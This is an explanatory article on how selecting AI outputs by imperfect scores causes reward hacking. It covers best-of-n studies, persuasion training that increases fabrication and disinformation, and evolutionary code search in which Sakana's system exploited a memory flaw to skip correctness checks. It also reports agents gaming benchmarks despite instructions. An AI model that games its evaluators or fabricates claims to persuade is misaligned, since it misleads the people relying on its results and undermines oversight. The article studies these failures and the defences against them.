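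Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

**√min(log M, K)**

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence allowed. Once K passes about log M, further selection brings no more benefit. Because the divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n − 1, the largest useful n grows about in proportion to M. The constant of proportionality depends on how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, so the formula does not give a safe n for any particular reward model.

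They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, peak quality closely followed the square root of log M. The pattern held when about a third of the labels differed from the large model's preferences, though the fit was looser. If it holds more widely, more data adds only a little room for selection. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √log M by 41%.

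### When a decline counts as reward hacking

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking in terms of a setting, such as n, that raises both the average proxy score and the divergence as it increases. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, average true quality is always lower than it was at that value, while the proxy score and the divergence keep rising. The largest such value is the hacking threshold. Reward hacking in this sense can occur even if the proposer doesn't change.

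In their main experiment, a small language model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and an established reward model supplied the true scores. The researchers used that model's preferences to train much smaller reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either with correct labels or with noise in 25% of them. They repeated each run four times.

Reward hacking sometimes appeared even with correct labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. In some runs, quality fell as soon as a second candidate was added, so using no selection worked best. In a few runs, quality stayed flat or fell at first and rose only with many candidates.

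The quality curve for best-of-n can have more than one turning point, so the theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that it has at most one is too strong as stated. Suppose that the unusual answers in the earlier example vary in quality just as ordinary ones do, and that the reward model merely adds 10 points to their scores. True quality then reaches about 1.6 at 100 candidates and drops to about 0.6 at 3,000, where a few unusual answers outscore all the ordinary ones. It rises to about 1.8 by 100,000 candidates, because the pipeline is choosing among about a hundred unusual answers. A search for the best n can therefore stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

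### Unsafe actions that look safe

In these experiments, a poor choice meant a poor answer. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, measured safety directly, using simulated robots. The proposer turns camera images and a written instruction into up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each sequence and scores it, weighting progress and safety equally. Touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand, for example, lowers the safety score. The robot follows the top-scoring sequence for five control steps, and then the process repeats.

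The researchers kept the proposer fixed and introduced errors into the predictions. They either added noise of about 10 centimetres to object positions or made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The table shows averages over 60 combinations of task and difficulty, with the three kinds of error pooled.

| Selection | Task completed safely | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
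| Best of 75, with prediction errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, with accurate predictions | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selecting with inaccurate predictions still helped slightly. It achieved about half of the gain in safe completion that accurate predictions did, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations.

Some groups of tasks did much worse. In the hardest tasks involving human hands, with an arm that was predicted to respond too strongly, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results, so it probably overstates the effect, but the decline persisted when they added more runs. The average predicted score also fell in this group, so the decline does not by itself meet the definition of reward hacking.

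Individual decisions provide better evidence. The researchers applied a stricter rule that discards every sequence with a predicted violation, then picks the one with the most predicted progress. Any unsafe action that remains is a false acceptance. When they applied this rule to the same saved decisions, using the noisy object positions, unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more unsafe actions that are predicted to be safe, and the rule picks one whenever it also has the most predicted progress. No rule that relies only on the same predictions can tell these actions from safe ones.

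Some of the increase may instead come from the rule abstaining less often. With 5 candidates, it took no action at 268 decisions because no candidate looked safe, but with 75 it always found one that did. Extra candidates can thus replace an abstention with a false acceptance, although the researchers did not test whether taking no action would have been safe.

The proposer was indifferent, and the quality of the predictions did not depend on the number of candidates. The selector's error rate on a randomly chosen candidate therefore stayed constant, but its error rate on the winner varied with the number of candidates. For best-of-n, the false acceptance rate in the odds rule has to be measured on winners, at the n that the pipeline will use.

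### What the remedies need to know

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, true quality rises with the proxy score up to about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The best number of candidates is 12 or 13, because the highest-scoring of that many is near the 92nd percentile on average. With 100 candidates, true quality is about 40% of its peak.

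Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best n using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. They suggest getting the true scores from a stronger model that would be too expensive to use on every request, so that model's mistakes affect the choice of n. The sample also has to include the rare answers that cause the decline, and the result may not hold for another proposer or another kind of prompt.

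A smaller n also lowers the n·p bound. Calculating this bound requires an estimate of p but no knowledge of the selector. To be 95% confident that dangerous answers make up less than one in a million, a developer would need about three million samples, none of them dangerous, and a reliable way to recognise dangerous answers. The other remedies change which candidate is selected but do not change this bound.

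Soft selection keeps the large pool but, instead of always taking the top score, picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. An answer with a greatly inflated score can still win, but it no longer wins every time it appears. In a test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy score was accurate except among the top 5% of answers, which it ranked in reverse. With about 50 or more candidates and a well-chosen λ, soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

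Khattar and colleagues tried four strengths of soft selection with 75 candidates. The table gives the results they highlight for each kind of error.

| Prediction error | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top score | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
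| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Each row uses a different strength, and no single strength was best for every error on both measures. To choose one, an operator would have to know what kind of error the predictions contain, or test on tasks with known outcomes. The gains are also small enough that chance could account for part of them. Two of the three flawed predictors had a higher rate of safe completion with soft selection than the accurate one had with ordinary best-of-n. If that difference is real, soft selection may also compensate for the score covering only the next five steps.

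The same study tried changing the weights on safety and progress to suit each kind of error. In the hardest human-hand tasks with an over-responsive arm, this reversed the decline, and violations fell from 6% to 4% as the pool grew from 30 to 75. But across the wider set of tasks, the new weights made both measures worse when the arm responded too weakly. The tuning procedure selected weights whose chosen sequences would score best under accurate predictions. With noisy object positions, it set the weight on safety to zero, evidently because the noisy safety predictions didn't help to choose such sequences, and violations rose slightly.

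Pessimistic scoring lowers the scores of answers that the reward model is unlikely to judge accurately. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its error is larger for unusual answers, so the pipeline uses that error to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. It subtracts a multiple of the error from each answer's score and selects the answer with the highest result.

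They trained the second network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested the method on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers from a small Llama model at the best n and at 512 candidates, the largest number tried.

| Selector | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
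|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the best selector took the most familiar answer without using the reward model. Adding the reward model's scores made the results worse there, even with the penalty.

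Pessimism needs less information than the other remedies, because the second network learns from the proposer's own answers without any labels. But someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and the best strength depends on how reliable the reward model is. Versions of the second network that reproduced the representations more accurately selected fewer correct answers, apparently because they also reproduced unusual representations well. Some of the gain may come simply from penalising badly formatted answers. In one case described by Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

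The method penalizes unfamiliar answers, which helps only if harmful answers are unusual. In the SusVibes tests of coding agents, most of the working solutions were insecure, so a penalty on unfamiliar code could count against the secure ones.

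## Selecting messages that persuade or sell

Selecting messages by an accurate score can still do harm if the score measures the wrong thing. A shop that always uses the pitch that sells best will use a false one whenever a false one sells best. That choice is correct by the shop's standard but is a false acceptance for the customer.

### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. The models wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and picked one. The researchers trained each model on the messages the majority picked and discarded the others. In a second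 version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The prompts told the models to stay true to the source material.

El and Zou then ran the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task. The simulated audience chose between the models' messages, and GPT-4o checked them for harm. The table gives the results for the version with comments. A win rate of 50% would mean no gain.

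| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Harm | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
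| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look neater than it is, because two of the three pairs in its summary combine results from different models or training methods. These are a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. The 14.0% rise is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27, which could easily be chance. The third pair, 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, comes from a single model, Qwen, whose posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49.

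"Disinformation" here is defined narrowly as a message containing a number that the source did not. GPT-4o flagged these messages, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. This check would miss false statements without numbers and would flag correct figures taken from elsewhere. The check for misrepresentation was broader. In one example, a pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone.

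El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not rise, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The measurements are noisy. Neither audience affected the untrained models, so their rates should have been the same both times, yet Llama's rate of disinformation on social media was 7.8% in one set of runs and 5.9% in the other. That gap is nearly as large as Llama's apparent improvement after training. Qwen's increase on social media is better supported, since the version with comments reached 4.8% with both audiences, up from 1.7% in one set of runs and 2.7% in the other.

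In a test with human participants, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's result. But this test covered only a case where misrepresentation barely rose. El and Zou did not test whether real readers also preferred Qwen's posts, where the harm grew most, and they suggest that real users might penalise fabrications they recognise.

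The experiment also lacks a model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the change comes from the audience's choices and how much from training. The n·p bound gives a partial check. Choosing between two messages can at most double the share of any kind of message, so a model that exactly reproduced the chosen posts would raise the disinformation rate from 1.7% to at most 3.3%. Qwen reached 4.0% without the comments and 4.8% with them. Either training made disinformation more common than it was in the chosen posts, or the 1.7% starting rate was an underestimate, as the second set of runs suggests.

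### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested selection on real people without changing the proposer. In three studies of 76,977 UK adults, most participants talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

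In some conversations, a reward model chose the replies. The researchers had trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the proposer wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, depending on the study, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted shift in opinion.

With two Llama models as proposers, this selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

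According to the paper's summary, methods that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. Selection accounts for one of the smaller reductions, which the next table lists in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model selects replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
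| Prompt to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 (average across studies) | −16 (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The two largest losses of accuracy came from changes to the proposer, through either its instructions or its developer's training. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations resembles El and Zou's method, but here accuracy improved. The training conversations all came from larger models, so the Llama models may have learned those models' accuracy as well as their style.

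The persuasion does not seem to have come from false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but persuasion did not rise. This is a weak test because the increase in inaccurate claims was so small. But across all the conditions, those with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

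The total number of claims did matter, since across prompts each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model's choices added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would explain only about 0.35 points of its 2.3-point gain. Whatever else the model selected for, false claims seem to have come in as a by-product.

Using every method at once can greatly increase the number of inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Those conversations contained about seven inaccurate claims on average (30% of 22.5 checkable claims), compared with about one in the average conversation (16% of 5.6).

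### Later tests

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested El and Zou's idea in a new setting but did not repeat their study. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could identify claims that the evidence did not support. The researchers trained the prosecutors by reinforcement learning, with a reward for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction and a small reward for correct formatting.

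When the juror started at a 10% probability of guilt, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor initially raised it by 49 points and the 8-billion-parameter one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, and fabrications had increased from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrications also increased in two tasks outside the training, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving nutrition advice. The prosecutors fabricated less with a juror who started at 50%, so having a juror who was harder to persuade seems to have increased fabrication.

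Wei and colleagues also examined 8,800 trials to see which strategies correlated with success. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change belief had some of the strongest correlations, but logical argument also correlated with success. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of winning. Unlike in the UK experiments, false claims were associated with persuasion here. A simulated juror may be easier to fool than a person, and the correlation does not prove that the fabrications themselves won the cases.

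*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence for the role of information. It compared newer models with elite debaters who had practised against the AI. The models were 4.1 points more persuasive, but lost this advantage when limited to human message lengths and writing speeds.

This finding may not extend to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that learning from a conversation was strongly associated with changes in attitude but not with changes in behaviour. A pipeline that selects for signatures or donations could therefore favour different messages, with different harms, than one that selects for changes of opinion.

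### Is the proposer at fault?

Selection can only return lies that the proposer writes, so some of the risk may come from the proposer. Some harms were rare before anyone selected for them, but others were already common. Before training, only 1–2% of El and Zou's sales pitches misrepresented the product, but about a quarter of the campaign statements used populist language, and Wei and colleagues' untrained prosecutors invented about one claim per trial. Selection also did not always make rare harms common, since the trained models still misrepresented products in less than 4% of pitches with either audience.

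Rarity offers less protection when selection and training repeat. Let p be the share of pitches that are deceptive, and w the chance that a deceptive pitch beats an honest one. After choosing the better of two, the deceptive share is

**p² + 2p(1 − p)w**

If 2% of pitches are deceptive (p) and customers choose a deceptive pitch over an honest one 56% of the time (w), one choice between two candidates raises the deceptive share only to 2.2%. If the proposer doesn't change, the share can never exceed 4%, even if deceptive pitches always win. But if the model learns to reproduce the winning mix and the process repeats, customers' small preference raises the share to about 6% after ten rounds and past half after 34.

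In a 2022 drug-design experiment, Urbina and colleagues made a generator meant for finding medicines search for poisons by changing little more than its selection criterion. The scoring normally penalised predicted toxicity, and they reversed it to reward toxicity instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, reports that the system generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. The researchers published the result as a warning and withheld operational details. They made none of the molecules, so the experiment did not test whether the predictions were right.

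Removing a model's ability to deceive would be difficult, because a model that can truthfully describe a silicone watch case can also call a leather one silicone. Teaching a model to recognise falsehoods does not solve the problem either. Wei and colleagues found that their prosecutor models often failed to recognise their own fabrications, so some were mistakes, not deliberate lies. When the researchers trained the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, while still rewarding persuasion, the number of misaligned strategies, which include fabrication and coercion, stayed almost the same.

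The proposer limits what a selector can achieve. In the UK experiments, the reward model made commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 only 0.6 points more persuasive on average. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were more alike, which left less to choose from. But a proposer whose replies vary little can still be consistently inaccurate, as the newer GPT-4o was.

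### Penalising deception in the score

Wei and colleagues first tried to fix the proposer while leaving the reward unchanged. Telling the prosecutors which strategies were acceptable reduced misaligned strategies by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Also training them on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 45% and 16%. Both effects faded during reinforcement learning, although the models trained on those examples stayed somewhat better. Prosecutors sometimes identified the forbidden strategies correctly in their written reasoning but still used them in their arguments.

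Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned strategy the judge model found, which is the same amount the prosecutor would gain by moving the juror 30 points.

| Training | Change in misaligned strategies, 4B and 8B models | Change in the juror's shift, 4B and 8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and penalty | −56.7% and −55.3% | +27.3% and +26.0% |
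| Guidance, penalty and clean examples | −72.1% and −60.5% | +31.0% and +48.5% |

When persuasion was the main reward and the prompt gave no guidance, the juror's shift had grown by 76% and 132%. A seller who adopts such a penalty would therefore give up some persuasive power that a competitor without one would keep. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced factual distortion. The same judge model set the penalties and counted the remaining violations, so some of the apparent improvement may be deception it missed.

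## Evolving programs against an automatic evaluator

Training a model on winning sales pitches can make a rare kind of pitch common, and the same compounding can happen without training. In evolutionary program search, a language model is given the programs that have scored best so far and writes variations on them, which an automatic evaluator then scores. The model's weights never change, but its candidates depend on earlier scores, so it is an adaptive proposer.

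Two Google DeepMind systems use this method: FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which runs a program and gives it a score.
2. The pipeline puts some of the better-scoring programs into a language model's prompt, along with any advice from the user.
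3. The model writes altered versions of them.
4. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones become examples for the next round.

The pipeline repeats the last three steps many times. FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 20 lines and uses millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, with stronger models and more feedback in the prompt.

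One example in the paper is a search for a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. A traditional search would add and remove links one at a time. AlphaEvolve changes programs instead, and in the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is a search method. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best network found so far, and its score is that of the best network it finds. One call to a language model can therefore start a search that covers millions of networks with little compute.

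Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 mathematical problems and matched it on 36. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a scheduling rule discovered by AlphaEvolve recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A rule with a hidden fault could have been deployed just as widely.

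### How an evaluator's error spreads

With independent sampling, the pipeline may return a candidate that benefits from an evaluator's error, but that candidate doesn't make later ones more likely to contain the same fault. In an evolutionary search, the falsely high score turns the candidate into an example that the model is instructed to improve on. Later versions therefore tend to inherit the fault, and a version that gains more from it replaces its parent. This can happen without the model detecting that the score is false or deliberately exploiting it.

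Feedback matters most when an exploit requires several changes to a program. Suppose it requires up to three, each of which raises the score a little and has a 1% chance of appearing in a new candidate. Independent draws find the exploit only if one candidate contains all the changes, whereas a search with feedback can keep each change and add the others later. The table shows the chance of finding the complete exploit within 1,000 candidates.

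| Changes needed | Independent draws | Search with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The n·p bound on best-of-n does not limit the risk here, because it assumes that the proposer stays the same. Feedback makes the complete exploit more likely as the search proceeds. The same arithmetic explains why evolutionary search can find good programs that depend on several separate ideas. A search guided only by scores cannot distinguish a real improvement from an exploit.

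Models may also copy faults that they recognise. Stash's *Trend 7 — RSI's failure modes are getting characterized* summarises a study, *Contextual Drag*, in which one wrong draft in the prompt lowered accuracy by 10–20% across 11 reasoning models. Models copied the structure of the draft's reasoning even when they correctly judged the draft wrong.

In AlphaEvolve's search mode, an error can spread through the objects as well as the programs, because each new program starts from the best object found so far. If that object has a false score, even programs that share no code with the one that found it will start from it.

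### Impossible scores in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of evaluator, or "verifier", critical to the quality of the results. They learned this on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself, relative to the square of the function's total size, stays as large as possible for every shift from 0 to 1. Mathematicians already knew of functions that score about 0.37 and had proved that none can score above 0.411.

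The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which approximates an area from a limited number of calculations. The model could propose any function, and every search eventually produced one so irregular that the approximation failed and gave an impossibly high score.

The theorem made this error easy to notice. A false score of 0.40 would have beaten the record without contradicting any known result, so it could have passed for a discovery.

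If they tried the problem again, Georgiev and colleagues would allow only step functions, which are constant over intervals of a fixed width. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so a finite number of sums gives the exact minimum. Restricting what the proposer may submit therefore makes an exact selector possible.

Other evaluators in the project checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere, or relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. In a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians, wrote that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding such faults. In one case, the team wanted polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances that were equal within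 a fixed tolerance, which also admits points so close together that all the distances between them are almost zero.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In these mathematical cases, the candidates exploited errors in a calculation. A candidate that runs alongside the code that grades it may also be able to interfere with the grading.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing faster kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the company's claim that the system's kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

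*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. The system first translated each task's PyTorch code into a working kernel, then asked several language models for faster versions, four at a time. The prompts listed up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, from slowest to fastest. An archive also supplied successful kernels as examples for related tasks. A wrong kernel that passed the check and appeared very fast could be listed last in the prompt, as the fastest example, and later be used as an example for other tasks.

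Outside users soon found problems. One measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a TechCrunch report that Kowatek reposted. OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer attributed the discrepancy to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code.

Sakana then admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check. According to the amended report, this exploit affected a small percentage of cases. The company said the system could also exploit faults in the benchmark's tasks, and apologised to readers. Lange and colleagues had checked their top kernels for accuracy and for signs of cheating, and Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system was reusing PyTorch's answers.

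*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at the Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes how a kernel that computes nothing can appear correct if an evaluator doesn't keep the kernel's output separate from the reference answer. Such a kernel will also appear extremely fast, so a search for speed will favour it over kernels that do the computation.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with revised results from a newer version of the system. They listed nearly 90 of 200 KernelBench tasks as flawed and recalculated the average speed-up without them.

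| Result | Speed-up over PyTorch |
|---|---|
| February, largest claim | 381 times |
| February, median of 250 tasks | 1.34 times |
| September, average of 200 tasks | 3.13 times |
| September, average without flawed tasks | 1.49 times |

Much of the lost speed-up came from flawed tasks rather than wrong answers. The February report had highlighted a speed-up of more than 50 times on multiplication by a diagonal matrix. The revised paper lists this task as flawed because the PyTorch reference did the multiplication inefficiently, which inflated the kernel's speed-up. In another task, the final steps cancelled out, so the correct output was the same whatever the input. A kernel that relied on this was 124 times faster than PyTorch. It gave the right answer to the task as written, but its speed would be of no use in a real application.

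In *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Ha puts the gain at closer to 10–100%, or 1.1 to 2 times. The median was far closer to this later estimate than the headline figures were. The large errors were concentrated among the largest gains, and the announcement took its headline figures from that group. Picking the most impressive results to publish therefore meant selecting again by the same faulty score.

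### How often the gains are false

*SpecBench* grew out of *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an earlier study of thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent configurations. The agents tried to improve code over many steps and saw their results on public tasks. The researchers also scored the code on hidden tasks and counted a run as reward hacking if its public score improved but its hidden score did not.

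By this measure, reward hacking occurred in 73.8% of attempts to speed up KernelBench kernels and in 46.8% of attempts on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-optimisation problems. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The rise with more steps is consistent with inherited errors, but the definition also includes more innocent failures. A kernel may be fast only for the input size used in the search, even if the correctness check has no fault. Lange and colleagues found that kernels for two simple neural-network operations lost some of their speed advantage on other input sizes, while the gains for a more complex operation carried over.

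If every run had the same chance of going wrong at each step and never recovered, a rate of 26.4% after 10 steps would imply about 95% after 100. The actual rate rose much more slowly, possibly because some tasks are much easier to exploit than others, or because some runs recover when a later change brings a real improvement.

The researchers also tried making agents stop and criticise their own work, either at random or after a large jump in score. On KernelBench, this lowered the rate of reward hacking by about 17–19 percentage points in some settings. On ALE-Bench, it had no consistent benefit and made reward hacking more common in some settings. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that models sometimes game a task despite instructions not to, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning.

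Better proposers may still help. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an evolutionary search repeatedly rewrote the software around a language model and kept the agents with the best grades. The researchers kept these grades separate from the scores that agents optimised during their work. On KernelBench tasks, which had played no part in the selection, later agents reward-hacked less, although the grades had never measured reward hacking. The study doesn't identify which rewrites caused the improvement, so it is hard to know whether another search would produce it.

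### Protecting the evaluator

Isolating the evaluator prevents a candidate from changing its own grade. The evaluator can run where the candidate cannot access it, keep the reference answers there, and measure time independently. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that preventing subversion is particularly hard when models can execute code. Isolation would address a memory exploit like Sakana's. It would not have helped with the task whose correct output was constant, or with the irregular functions in the overlap problem, which never interfered with the evaluator.

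Fixing exploits one at a time is a weaker defence. KernelBench's developers found that new exploits appeared after each repair and were often harder to detect. An evolutionary search must also rescore its stored programs after the evaluator is repaired, or programs with false scores can remain as examples. Sakana labelled 17,481 kernels in its released archive as correct and recommended them for training other models, so an exploit among them could have spread beyond the original search.

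Exact arithmetic removes approximation errors, but an exact score can guide a search poorly. Georgiev and colleagues found that scores which change smoothly sometimes work better than counts, because they show when a candidate is getting closer. A search can use a smooth score and still lead to an exact result. In one problem, the team looked for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The evaluator added up the overlaps, which gave the search a smooth score to reduce. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, the team could use known mathematical results to prove that an exact arrangement existed. This raised the record from 592 spheres to 593.

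For some other constructions, a second AI system wrote a proof. In one case, a third system translated the proof into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. When a proof in four dimensions was too difficult to translate, the mathematicians checked it by hand. This follows the standard in Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, which calls for either a proof a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies the result. A kernel's speed can't be proved this way, because it depends on the hardware and has to be measured.

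Hidden tasks can catch programs that work only on the examples used in the search. They are less useful if the same faulty evaluator scores them, since a program that exploits the evaluator would succeed there too. They also stop being hidden once the search uses their scores to choose its next examples.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used separate data in this way. They had AlphaEvolve design probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The final tests included kinds of data absent from training, such as very long prompts. One evolved probe outperformed the baseline designs. However, the researchers warn that their techniques do little against people who adapt their requests to avoid detection.

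A model that reads the code can find faults that a score doesn't reflect. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents tasks that were easy to cheat on, for example by altering the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases of cheating, and hidden tests added little. But if a pipeline feeds the judge's verdicts back into the search, later programs can adapt to the judge's mistakes as well.

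Human review is most useful when a result looks too good. For kernels, the Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing the measured time with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations per second. Any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must therefore be wrong or mismeasured. This check would miss a false speed-up that stays within the limit. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports an average speed-up of 1.56 times, so a false speed-up of 1.5 times would look ordinary.

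Reviewers can also check candidates in order of score, starting with the highest. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this with Sakana's archive. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If a review found that this kernel gamed the task or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

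This is rejection sampling with the most suspicious candidates first. If the first 20 candidates are exploits and the review misses each one independently 10% of the time, it has an 88% chance of accepting one of them. But if all 20 inherited the same fault, the review may catch all of them or miss all of them, and the chance of accepting one could be as low as 10%. A reviewer who finds the fault in one program can check that program's ancestors and descendants for it, if the pipeline has recorded which examples each program came from.

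## Checking AI-written proofs in Lean

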